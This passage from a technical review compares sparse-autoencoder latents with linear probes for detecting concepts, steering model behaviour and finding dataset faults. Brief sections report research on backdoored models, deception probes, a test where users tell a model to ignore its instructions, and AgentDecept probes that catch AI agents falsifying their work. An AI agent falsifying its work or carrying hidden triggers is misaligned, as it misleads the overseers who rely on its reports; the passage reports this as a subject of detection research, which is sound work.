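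OpenAI researchers Tillman and Mossing (2025) found a similar pattern in GPT-4o. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, they used an autoencoder with about 512,000 latents to detect harassment, violence, false answers and the sentiment of film reviews. Max-pooled latents generally beat a last-token probe on raw activations, except on sentiment when there was little training data. For sentiment, the last token seems to hold most of the information, while the others seem to add noise. Tillman and Mossing didn't test an attention-pooled probe, so their results don't show whether latents would have beaten one.

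When labels were scarce, Tillman and Mossing's best method was one they call prompted probing. They added a question after the text, such as whether the passage contained violence, and trained an ordinary probe on the final token. This makes the model gather the relevant information at that token, but it requires running the model on extra tokens. Adding latents to this method improved it little. They also report that a much smaller model, finetuned for content moderation, did as well as their best methods or slightly better on harassment and violence, so a probe isn't always the strongest alternative to an autoencoder.

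### Harmful requests at Google DeepMind

Smith and colleagues looked in more depth at the task of recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with held-out prompt variations. Some variations left a request harmful but made it look different, while others kept alarming text but asked for something harmless, such as a list of synonyms.

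The dense probe's AUC was 1.0 on both the training prompts and similar new prompts, and 0.999 on the shifted ones. The best single latent couldn't fit even the training prompts well. Probes with 5 to 20 latents were close to perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on the shifted ones. The researchers had expected the opposite because they thought sparse probes would ignore accidental patterns that a dense probe would pick up.

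To see whether the autoencoder had lost the information, they trained dense probes on its reconstructions. The table shows how much AUC fell compared with a probe on the original activations.

| Autoencoder | Training prompts | Similar prompts | Shifted prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Finetuned on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A drop of 0.048 takes the AUC from 0.999 to about 0.95, so a random harmful prompt scores below a random harmless one about 5% of the time instead of 0.1%. Tests on familiar prompts alone would have shown almost no loss.

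Bricken and colleagues had earlier seen the same problem when they trained a classifier on the reconstruction error alone, the part of the activation that the latents don't explain. It did about as well as one trained on the latents. They suggested that the cause was shrinkage, which leaves part of every feature in the error. Shrinkage can't be the main reason in Gemma Scope, whose JumpReLU autoencoders largely avoid it. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, the latents may represent the right concepts badly, or the dictionary may lack some of them. Accidental patterns may also have latents just as clean as the ones for the real concept, in which case limiting a probe to a few latents wouldn't favor the right ones.

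### Whether a perfect autoencoder would win

The DeepMind team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders after this and other disappointing results. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had said that a complete and crisp decomposition into concepts should have done better at this task. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that even a perfect decomposition, with every latent understandable and nothing missing, might not produce sparse probes that generalise much better than dense ones. In his view, the experiment tested the idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the autoencoder is.

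Nanda answered that probing was only one reason for the change of direction. Attempts at other practical tasks had also failed, the latents had problems such as absorption, and the few successes seemed niche or contrived. Nanda also argued that the probing result was relevant because people need to detect harmful intent. A slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but the large gap suggested a "failure to find the right concepts", either because the model has no concept of harmful intent or because the autoencoder missed it.

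Marks's logic seems right. Even with a perfect autoencoder, where $e = 0$ in the equation for $w \cdot x$ above, the dense probe can use every latent while the sparse one uses only $k$. If people judge a request harmful based on 200 small considerations, each with its own perfect latent, a probe that uses 20 of those latents will miss cases that the dense probe catches. But the lost 0.048 is harder to explain this way. A dense probe on the reconstruction can use any number of latents, so that part of the gap comes from the autoencoder.

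Nanda's practical point holds whether the latents failed because they were inaccurate or because the concept was complicated, since the reason matters little if you need a detector for harmful requests.

Marks thought a fairer test would let people use what they know about the latents, for example by excluding those that look irrelevant. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something close to this on three shifted datasets. They had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their labels were, then kept only the top one. This raised the AUC on shifted text by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another. The third result is unclear, because they report a gain of 0.077 from pruning but conclude that the task needs all eight latents. Overall, the gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift. The chosen latents often failed on the new text, like the living-room latent that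 did not activate on French.

### Toxic text in thirteen languages

*Qwen-Scope* uses a simpler method that fits no weights at all. For each language, the Qwen Team took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts and measured how often each latent was active anywhere in a text of each kind:

$$\Delta_i = P(\text{latent } i \text{ active} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(\text{latent } i \text{ active} \mid \text{clean})$$

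The classifier uses the one to ten latents with the highest $\Delta_i$ and labels a text toxic if any of them is active on any token. Each decision is easy to trace to a particular latent and word. On 1,000 held-out English texts, F1 was above 0.90 for both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B.

Using more latents helped very little, perhaps because each added latent can cause the rule to flag more clean texts. If ten latents were each active on 3% of clean texts, independently of one another, at least one would be active on about 26% of those texts.

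The Qwen Team took latents chosen on English text and used them to detect toxic text in other languages. The latents worked well for Russian and French, less well for Arabic and Chinese, and worst for Amharic. Transfer was better with the larger model. Half of the test texts were toxic, so a classifier that labeled every text toxic would have an F1 of 0.67. A score for a distant language needs to be well above that to be good evidence of transfer.

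The Qwen Team compared this classifier only with versions of itself that used different layers, numbers of latents and amounts of data. They did not compare it with a linear probe or an existing toxicity classifier, so the results show that the method works but not that it is better than either. The classifier kept 99% of its performance with a tenth of the selection data, which the Qwen Team presents as an advantage over training a classifier. But the method still needs labels, and a linear probe could have been trained on the same labels.

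Other evidence on translation is mixed. Bricken and colleagues found that latents worked better than raw activations on translated and encoded prompts. Tillman and Mossing found the reverse when they trained on English and tested on other languages, and Kantamneni and colleagues also included translations in their shifted datasets. The studies used different autoencoders, tasks and kinds of pooling, so it isn't safe to assume that a latent will generalize to another language better than a probe.

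### Comparisons from 2026

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) extends these comparisons to a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, and a harder concept, deception. It tested probes using latents and raw activations from the same layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. The latents gave no clear overall improvement. They helped some probes, though not consistently, on cases where the pressure to lie involved possible harm, perhaps by separating deception from other safety concerns.

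Latents did better in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. On three of five tasks with Qwen3-14B, the best single latent outscored every other method, including a difference-in-means vector and classifiers trained on many latents at once. But on one task with Qwen3-32B, the best latent scored 0.64, while another method scored 0.81.

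With very few positive examples, the choice of training data can matter as much as the type of probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained several kinds of probe, some of them on latents, with between one and ten positive examples. Using all the available negatives instead of balancing the classes raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spotting spam with Gemma 2 9B (1,750 negatives) and by 0.055 for spotting dishonesty in Llama 3.3 70B (340 negatives). Having a language model write a few extra positive examples helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Adding too many made most probes worse, but the latent-based probes kept improving even with 10 or 20 times the original number, which slightly favours latents if most of your examples are synthetic.

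Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a commercial detector for personal information in the text handled by the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Probes on latents generalized from synthetic training data to real data much better than other probes. Goodfire is an interpretability company reporting on its own product, so others need to replicate the result, but it fits what Tyagi and Heimersheim saw with synthetic examples.

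Both methods can fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives an example with three features, two active at a time. The training data pairs the first feature with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. Even an autoencoder trained with the correct answers failed to reconstruct the missing pair. Sparse coding, which searches for a separate code for each activation, recovered all three features.

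The triangle from the first section shows why a linear probe can fail as well. If the three features have strengths $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the score along the first direction is

$$d_1 \cdot x = a_1 - 0.5\,(a_2 + a_3)$$

With the first feature at 0.4 and the second at 1, the score is −0.1, below the score of 0 when nothing is active. No other direction or threshold works for every combination of strengths, because the features are packed into too few dimensions. A search for the sparsest non-negative code would recover the correct strengths, (0.4, 1, 0). Real models have far more dimensions, so this failure should be milder there, but it is still a reason to test a detector on combinations missing from its training examples.

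### Choosing a detector

A linear probe is a good first choice if you have labelled examples of the concept. It trains in seconds and needs only one weighted sum per token. It's worth trying attention pooling when the evidence could be anywhere in the text, or a last-token probe when the model has a natural place to gather the evidence, such as the end of a user's message. A handful of positive examples can be enough if you have plenty of negatives.

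A high AUC doesn't guarantee a usable detector with either method. *AgentDecept* (2026) trained linear probes to catch AI agents that falsify their work. The falsification probe had an AUC of 0.979, but it caught 57% of cases when the threshold was set to raise false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and only 19% at 1%. It is therefore better to compare detectors at the false-alarm rate you can tolerate. Setting the threshold requires many negative examples, since 1,000 of them produce only about 10 false alarms at a rate of 1%, give or take three.

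Latents are most useful when you have no labelled examples. You can search the latent labels of a released autoencoder for the concept, test the matching latents on a few texts you write yourself, and use the best one as a detector. A failed search doesn't mean that no suitable latent exists, as the mislabelled Italy latent showed. You can also ask the model whether a text contains the concept, which Tillman and Mossing found to be a strong baseline, or have a language model write examples for training a probe. Latents make more sense if you want to search a large collection of text for many concepts, because running the model once gives you the activity of the latents for all of them.

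Sparse autoencoders can also help when your labels mix up two concepts. If nearly all the nurses in your training data are women and nearly all the professors are men, a probe for profession may learn gender, and more data of the same kind won't correct it. With an autoencoder, you can see which latents the classifier relies on and remove those about gender, without any examples that separate gender from profession. Marks considers this kind of problem a better use of interpretability than ordinary classification, but acknowledges that in one test of this case, deleting gendered words from the text also worked well.

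Finally, you may need to explain each decision, for instance to someone reviewing flagged messages. A rule based on a few latents lets the reviewer see which latent was active and on which word. If the rule is less accurate than a dense probe, you can add a second score based on the reconstruction error. Bricken and colleagues found that this made the rule as accurate as the probe, though the reviewer can't interpret the second score.

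## Changing a model's behaviour through single latents

A latent that detects a concept accurately can still be useless for steering. Detection only requires reading the model's activations, but steering changes them and works only if the later layers respond as intended.

### Adding, clamping and removing

The simplest operation is the addition defined earlier, $h' = h + \alpha d$, where $d$ is now a latent's decoder direction. It requires only one vector addition per token and no encoder. The shift is the same on every token, whether or not the latent was already active.

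Clamping sets the latent to a chosen value $c$. You encode the activation, replace the latent's value $f_i$ with $c$, decode the result, and add back the reconstruction error, $e = h - \hat{h}$. Everything except the edited latent cancels, which leaves

$$h' = h + (c - f_i)\,d_i$$

Clamping is therefore addition with a strength that depends on the token. If the latent is inactive, clamping it to 5 adds $5d_i$. If it is already at 8, the same clamp subtracts $3d_i$, so an edit meant to strengthen the concept weakens it. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) uses addition rather than clamping for this reason.

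Removing a latent means clamping it to zero, which subtracts $f_i d_i$. This does nothing where the latent is inactive, so it misses any cases that a more specific latent has absorbed. A more thorough method subtracts the whole component of $h$ along $d_i$, including what other latents contribute. If $d_i$ has length 1, this component is $(h \cdot d_i)\,d_i$.

Some implementations skip the last step of clamping and pass the edited reconstruction to the model without adding the reconstruction error $e$. This removes everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, on every token, even if the edit is tiny, so some of the damage to the output is unrelated to the latent. With an explained variance of 80%, the length of $e$ is typically about $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$ times the activation's distance from the mean.

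### Strength against fluency

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) amplified a latent that promotes words for hair, at increasing strengths, and had Gemma 2 continue the sentence "She saw a". At low strength, the latent had no visible effect. At moderate strength, the model wrote about a girl whose hair was a mess, and at high strength it repeated "hair" over and over.

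This collapse happens partly because later layers rescale their input to a fixed size. Suppose an activation has length 100 and you add a vector of length 300 at right angles to it. The sum has length 316, so after rescaling, the original activation is only about 32% of its former size. The added vector is also the same on every token, which makes repetition likely.

The right steering strength differs between latents, so you usually have to try several strengths for each one. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that the arrangement of nearby decoder directions partly predicts how much strength a latent needs. The prediction was weaker in deep layers. In Qwen3-8B, the arrangement predicted which latents would respond to steering at all, but not how much strength the responsive ones needed.

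Steering can also disturb things you didn't mean to change. For 300 latents in each of four models, Duan measured how consistently steering with each latent changed the next-token scores across contexts, and how many latents in a later layer it disturbed. Simple statistics about a latent helped predict both, but the most useful statistic differed between models. Choosing latents by these predictions improved both measures in GPT-2 Small, but only one in each of the other models.

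### The AxBench comparison

The main comparison of steering methods is *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues. It covers two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from automatic labels for Gemma Scope latents, so the autoencoder always had a latent that supposedly matched. The other methods learned each concept from 144 examples written by a language model, half of which contained the concept.

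Prompting uses an instruction, also written by a language model, that tells Gemma to include the concept. LoRA and LoReFT are finetuning methods that train a small number of added parameters. LoRA adds them to the model's weights, while LoReFT uses them to edit its activations. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction to detect the concept and steer towards it at the same time. The autoencoder appears twice in the table, once with the latent whose label supplied the concept and once with the latent that best separated the training examples.

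To test steering, Wu and colleagues gave each method ten instructions per concept. Methods with an adjustable strength tried 14 values, with five instructions for choosing the best one and the other five for the final score. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept ($C$), whether it followed the instruction ($I$) and whether it was fluent ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

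$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of $3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5$. If the last score drops to 0, the overall score is 0, although the ordinary average would be 1.33. An answer therefore scores 0 overall if it is fluent but ignores the concept, or if it mentions the concept in every line but makes no sense.

In the table, detection is the average AUC over the four sites, and the last four columns give the steering score at each site.

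| Method | Detection | Steering average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full finetuning (20 concepts) | – | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
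| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

Choosing latents with labelled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so inaccurate labels on the latents caused much of the autoencoder's poor result in detection. But the detection test was easy. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so vocabulary alone was usually enough to identify the concept.

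Better selection did not improve steering. The gap between detection and steering is even clearer for the linear probe, which has nearly the best detection score in the table and the worst steering score. A probe only needs to separate two groups, which it can do partly by cancelling out unrelated variation. Adding its weights to an activation therefore also pushes the model along that unrelated variation.

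Difference-in-means beat the latents on only about 59% of concepts, while prompting beat them on about 95%. With every method, the model followed instructions less well as steering strength increased. In the later layers, the concept became steadily more noticeable as strength increased, but in the earlier layers it faded when the strength was too high.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their concept lists lean towards single words, and that poor labels explain at least part of the latents' weak performance. Adding a single vector can steer well, but these latents mostly supplied the wrong direction. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) trained a separate vector for each of the same concepts and scored 0.892 at layer 20 of the 9B model, compared with 0.191 for the latents.

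### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Arad and colleagues thought the problem was which latents AxBench had used. They give each latent an output score, calculated as follows.

1. Find the 20 tokens that the latent's decoder direction promotes most when treated as the model's final activation.
2. Run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with the latent strongly amplified.
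3. Take whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest among all possible next tokens, and multiply its probability by a factor that is close to 1 for high ranks.

A high output score means that amplifying the latent makes the model produce the words the latent's direction points to. Computing the score needs no labelled examples and took about six seconds per latent. One latent in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" but had an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Most latents in the first half of the model behaved like this one, while high output scores were concentrated in the last third.

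They then reran AxBench on the 9B model and kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1.

| Steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latents, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents, rerun with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as AxBench reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |

Part of the two- to threefold improvement that the paper reports comes from the rerun. At layer 31, the score rose from 0.140 to 0.387 before any filtering, which is three-quarters of the total gain. Arad and colleagues used a different judge and different instructions. They also averaged each rating over a concept's answers before taking the harmonic mean, while AxBench took the harmonic mean for each answer and then averaged. Their order can never give a lower score than AxBench's. If one answer gets 2 on all three ratings and another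 gets 2, 2 and 0 because it lacks the concept, AxBench's order gives 1 and theirs gives $3/(1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5$.

The filter also drops concepts for which the autoencoder has no usable latent left. The filtered scores average only the latents that passed, while the ReFT-r1 scores cover every concept. The remaining concepts may have been easier for every method. The output score is still a quick and useful check, since it can rule out a latent before you spend time testing strengths.

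Another way to improve selection is to use several latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour are often not the best ones for steering. It suggests adding latents that point in a similar direction to a probe, because feature splitting may have spread the concept across them. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) combined 100 latents in Gemma 2 9B and beat a prompt in five of seven modes. However, for each mode it compared the best steering result over 17 strengths and two budgets with the result of a single prompt.

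### Relabelled latents and the LoRA comparison

Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026) makes a stronger claim, that latents can come close to LoRA's score on AxBench if people use supervised data to choose and label them.

Their data came from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent and tag, they measured how well the tag could be predicted from the share of a post's tokens that activated the latent. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best matches. They steered the chat version of Gemma 2 9B by clamping each latent and adding back the reconstruction error, with the latent's tag as the target concept.

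For several forums, the latents scored about the same as LoRA did in AxBench, where its results for this model were 0.602 and 0.580. But those results came from the earlier paper, and LoRA wasn't trained on the new concepts. Prompting scored higher than the latents, and it did better with the new tags than with the old labels, probably because a tag like "baseball" is easier to follow. LoRA might have improved with the new tags too.

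AxBench may also understate how well LoRA performs. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tuned LoRA's learning rate on AxBench and reached 0.914 on Gemma 2 2B, compared with original scores of about 0.64 for that model.

Supervision seems to account for most of the gain that isn't due to easier concepts. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered 100 random latents towards their existing automatic labels, the scores were close to AxBench's, so clamping and the other changes to the method probably contributed little. Results fell only modestly without the output score, the one selection step that doesn't use the tags. The selected latents also steered better than random ones when both kept their automatic labels. The tags therefore helped to find better latents as well as to name them, though the paper doesn't separate the two effects precisely.

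This doesn't explain why AxBench gained nothing from choosing latents with labelled examples. A possible reason is that AxBench required a latent for each of 500 concepts chosen in advance, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the 50 best matches. Their result is good evidence that some latents cause what an accurate label describes, but much weaker evidence that you can find such a latent for the concept you need.

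### Steering as a development tool

*Qwen-Scope* uses latents to correct a model's behaviour in three ways. The first is steering, as in the earlier example where suppressing a latent for Chinese text stopped a model from mixing languages. The Qwen Team also found that the latent's encoder score rises over several tokens before a switch into Chinese. Subtracting the latent's direction from the final layer just before the switch point made switches less common, while subtracting the direction for an unrelated language had almost no effect.

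Steering like this has to run every time the model generates text. The second use, which comes from *SASFT* (2025), builds the correction into the model's weights through an extra loss during finetuning:

$$L = L_{\text{next token}} + \lambda \sum_{s \in S} \mathrm{ReLU}(z_s - a_s)$$

Here $S$ is a set of latents for the unwanted language, $z_s$ is latent $s$'s encoder score, and $a_s$ is its usual score on text in the intended language. The extra term penalises only scores above $a_s$. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained any text in the unwanted language after finetuning on 210,000 examples.

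| Model and unwanted language | Ordinary finetuning | With reinforcement learning added | With the latent loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Chinese | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Russian | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Korean | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, Russian | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, Korean | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

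The method worked very well on the smaller model. On Qwen3-8B, it barely beat reinforcement learning for Chinese, the most common problem. Scores on other benchmarks rose or fell by up to about three points, so the extra loss term may have hurt performance on some of them.

The third use deals with endless repetition, a fault so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning has few chances to correct it. The Qwen Team looked for latents whose activity grew between the first and last occurrence of a repeated token. Amplifying these latents caused repetition, and suppressing them reduced it. They were also active during harmless repetition, such as restating a question on request, so a loss that suppressed them could have damaged a normal ability.

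One team used latents to produce bad examples for reinforcement learning. In each group of answers to a training prompt, they steered one answer towards repetition so that the reward would train the model to avoid it. Repetition fell much faster and further than with ordinary reinforcement learning in all three models they tested. Scores on a multilingual maths test rose by 2 to 6 points, while instruction-following fell by 1 to 2 points. The comparison doesn't include a simpler source of bad examples, such as a sentence copied many times, so it's unclear how much the latents added.

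The team had first tried to steer the model towards better answers, but steering couldn't produce correct reasoning over several steps and risked teaching the model unnatural text. Bad examples don't have this problem because the model learns to avoid them.

Changing latents has been less successful at removing knowledge. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) found that setting biology latents to zero was ineffective, and that clamping them to negative values caused side effects similar to or larger than those of an existing finetuning method.

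### When to prompt, finetune or steer

A prompt is the best thing to try first, because it needs no training and larger models follow prompts better. On 100 AxBench concepts with Gemma 3 27B, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* reports scores of 1.55 for prompts and 1.27 for its best trained vectors. Prompts are less reliable when users try to override them. In a test where the same model had to obey a rule while the user told it to ignore its instructions, a prompt placed before the user's message scored 0.28 and a trained vector scored 0.73.

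Finetuning makes more sense than steering if you want a permanent change and have good examples of the behaviour. It's also better when the model has to learn something new, since steering can only push it towards what it already represents.

A difference-in-means vector is worth trying if you have a few dozen examples with the behaviour and a few dozen without it, and want an effect you can adjust or switch off. It takes minutes to compute, but its AxBench scores were low. If it isn't strong enough, training a vector on the same examples should work much better.

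A latent is most useful when you have no examples, or when you don't yet know what is causing a fault. You can look at which latents are active on a bad answer, suppress the likely causes, and see whether the fault disappears. To steer towards a concept, it's best to shortlist several latents, discard those with low output scores, and test the rest at a range of strengths. You can then compare the best one with a plain prompt on the same instructions to see whether it is worth the extra work.

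## Discovering patterns nobody specified in advance

Prompts, probes and steering vectors all require a concept that somebody has already named. An autoencoder can also help when nobody has named the concept, because it produces a long list of candidate patterns to search. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this difference explains why autoencoders have done badly in some studies and well in others.

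### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues, who include the researchers behind the theory of atomic features, sort published results by whether researchers specified the concept in advance. The failures came from tasks where they did, such as detecting whether a name belongs to a basketball player or making a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge. In the successes, researchers began with a question and used the autoencoder to help answer it. In one study, they looked for concepts that predict how much engagement a news headline gets. In another, they examined what a language model represents after writing the first line of a rhyming couplet, and found active units for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit", which later ended the second line.

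An unknown concept in this sense can be familiar. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not know that it predicts clicks.

A latent that is a poor detector can still be useful for discovery, as long as you test the idea it suggests without relying on it. Suppose a latent suggests that headlines about protests attract readers. You can have people or a language model mark every headline about protests, then compare the clicks. Even if the latent missed half of those headlines, it would still have given you the right idea.

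The distinction adds to the old results by giving a reason why the same faults do more harm in one kind of task than in the other. However, the later check catches only false leads. If the autoencoder has no latent for a pattern, or absorption has split the pattern across several latents, checking the other candidates won't reveal what is missing.

The distinction is weaker as an account of the evidence. Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing the results, and the evidence on the two sides differs in quality. The failures come from large comparisons with strong baselines. Among the successes, the headline study produced more statistically significant hypotheses than any of its baselines, which included topic models, prompting, and the same procedure without the autoencoder. But the couplet study used transcoders, and although its researchers confirmed the finding by intervening on the model,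 Peng and colleagues mention no comparison with another method of discovering it. A fair test needs discovery tasks on which other methods are also tried seriously.

### Comparing two sets of text

The basic method compares two collections of text, such as the answers of two chatbots or the two classes of a labelled dataset.

1. Divide both collections at random into a search half and a confirmation half.
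2. Run the search half through one language model that has an autoencoder. This model is the reader, and it needn't be the model that wrote the text.
3. For each latent, count the texts in each collection where it is active on at least one token, and rank the latents by the difference.
4. Label the latents at the top of the list.
5. Repeat the count for those latents on the confirmation half. Then have a person or a language model judge whether each text has the property in the label, without knowing which collection it came from.

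Step 5 is necessary because a dictionary has so many latents. Here is an invented example with 65,536 of them. You send prompts at random to one of two chatbots, A and B, and search 1,000 answers from each. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of answers where a latent is active, and $p$ is their average, the usual test statistic for $n$ answers per chatbot is

$$z = \frac{p_A - p_B}{\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}}$$

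| Label | Active in A | Active in B | $z$ | p-value | p-value × 65,536 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offers further help | 150 | 60 | 6.56 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.000003 |
| Mentions trade-offs | 120 | 60 | 4.69 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.18 |
| Uses numbered lists | 85 | 60 | 2.16 | 0.03 | Over 1 |

All three differences would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 in a single test. But if the chatbots were identical, up to about 3,300 of the 65,536 latents would pass it by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests, and only the first latent still passes.

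The second difference can still prove significant in the confirmation half. If you carry forward the 20 latents with the largest differences, you only need to correct for 20 tests. Suppose the trade-offs latent is active in 112 of the new answers from A and 64 of those from B. Then $z$ is 3.79 and the p-value is 0.00015, or 0.003 after the correction, so the difference is probably real. It has shrunk from 6 percentage points to 4.8, which is expected because a latent ranks near the top of a list partly by luck.

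A difference can be statistically significant and still uninteresting. Suppose a latent is active on one token in 1,000 in both chatbots' answers, independently on each token. It will be active at least once in 33% of 400-token answers, but in only 18% of 200-token answers. If one chatbot writes longer answers, thousands of latents will differ for this reason alone, so it's best to cut the texts to the same length before comparing them.

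### Finding faults in datasets

If the two collections are the positive and negative examples for a classifier, the largest differences between them show what the classifier might learn by mistake. Smith and colleagues found their question-mark latent this way. Their harmful and harmless prompts differed in other formatting details, such as endings in brackets, and the researchers removed these differences before comparing probes with latents.

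They doubt they would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data. A probe that relied on question marks would have scored very well on test prompts from the same sources. Cleaning the data therefore probably helped the linear probe that went on to beat the latents. Because the fault was in the data, the cleaning also didn't depend on which model they planned to probe. You could use a small model with a public autoencoder to check a dataset meant for a much larger one.

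Kantamneni and colleagues found faults in two public datasets. The first was CoLA, a standard collection of English sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent in a million-latent autoencoder seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, with an AUC of 0.76. When the researchers read the sentences where the latent conflicted with the label, many that were labeled grammatical looked ungrammatical. They then used three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label for 25% of them. Native speakers had disagreed with 13% of the labels in an earlier check, so the language models may be stricter, but both figures are high for a standard test.

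On the sentences with disputed labels, the single latent agreed with the language models considerably more often than a logistic regression trained on CoLA did. The regression had learned from the faulty labels, while the autoencoder learned the latent without labels.

The second dataset contained text by people and by ChatGPT. A latent that separated the two with an AUC of 0.82 responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a detector could do well by looking at the last character.

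The researchers also found both faults with simpler tools. For CoLA, they trained a logistic regression on the raw activations and read the sentences where its predictions differed from the labels. For the ChatGPT data, they ran the regression on 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it scored punctuation highest. Smith and colleagues suspect this method would have exposed their question marks as well.

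Latents still have the advantage that they can list the differences between the two classes separately. A probe combines them all into a single score, so a strong accidental cue can hide a weaker one. Marks also points out that reading a probe's highest-scoring examples is a form of interpretability. On that view, the result weakens the case for autoencoders but doesn't show that looking inside the model was unnecessary.

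The same approach works on data that has a score instead of two classes. Peng and colleagues describe a study of the human preferences that developers use to train chatbots. The study used latents to find that the people choosing between answers often favoured toxic ones and tended to reject those that emphasised environmental sustainability.

### Tracking what models write

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest test of the method on ordinary text. The researchers ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B and a public autoencoder with 65,536 latents, trained on conversations. They first checked that the method could recover differences they already knew about, using film descriptions of different genres and answers in different tones. The top five latents scored about 0.75 for genre and 0.8 for tone in similarity to the true difference,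 where 0.5 meant related and 1 meant the same.

They then compared the autoencoder with two methods that use only a language model. In both, the model proposes differences between pairs of answers to the same prompt. One method then summarises these differences, and the other groups them into clusters. Each method could produce up to ten hypotheses, which another language model checked against every answer. The autoencoder's hypotheses described larger differences on average. For instance, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities in the prompt about 20 percentage points more often than the nine other models in the comparison. The methods without an autoencoder cost two to eight times as much, largely because they must reread all the text for each new comparison, while the latent counts can be reused.

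This comparison favors the autoencoder in two ways. It counts only the tokens used, so it leaves out the work of training the autoencoder, which somebody else had already done. The score is also higher for larger differences in frequency, which the method itself uses to choose its latents. The language models tended to propose broader qualities, such as flawed reasoning, which could be more useful to know about even if the difference is smaller.

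Jiang and colleagues also compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, looking for latents that became more common with each release. Answers increasingly acknowledged trade-offs, and in GPT-4.1 they began to end with personalised offers of further help. Newer models were also more likely to treat objects as people, but only in role-play. The researchers checked this with 185 new role-play prompts, and GPT-5 treated objects as people almost every time.

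The role-play trend came from looking at pairs of latents, one in the prompt and one in the answer. To measure how strongly two latents $i$ and $j$ go together, Jiang and colleagues use normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}$$

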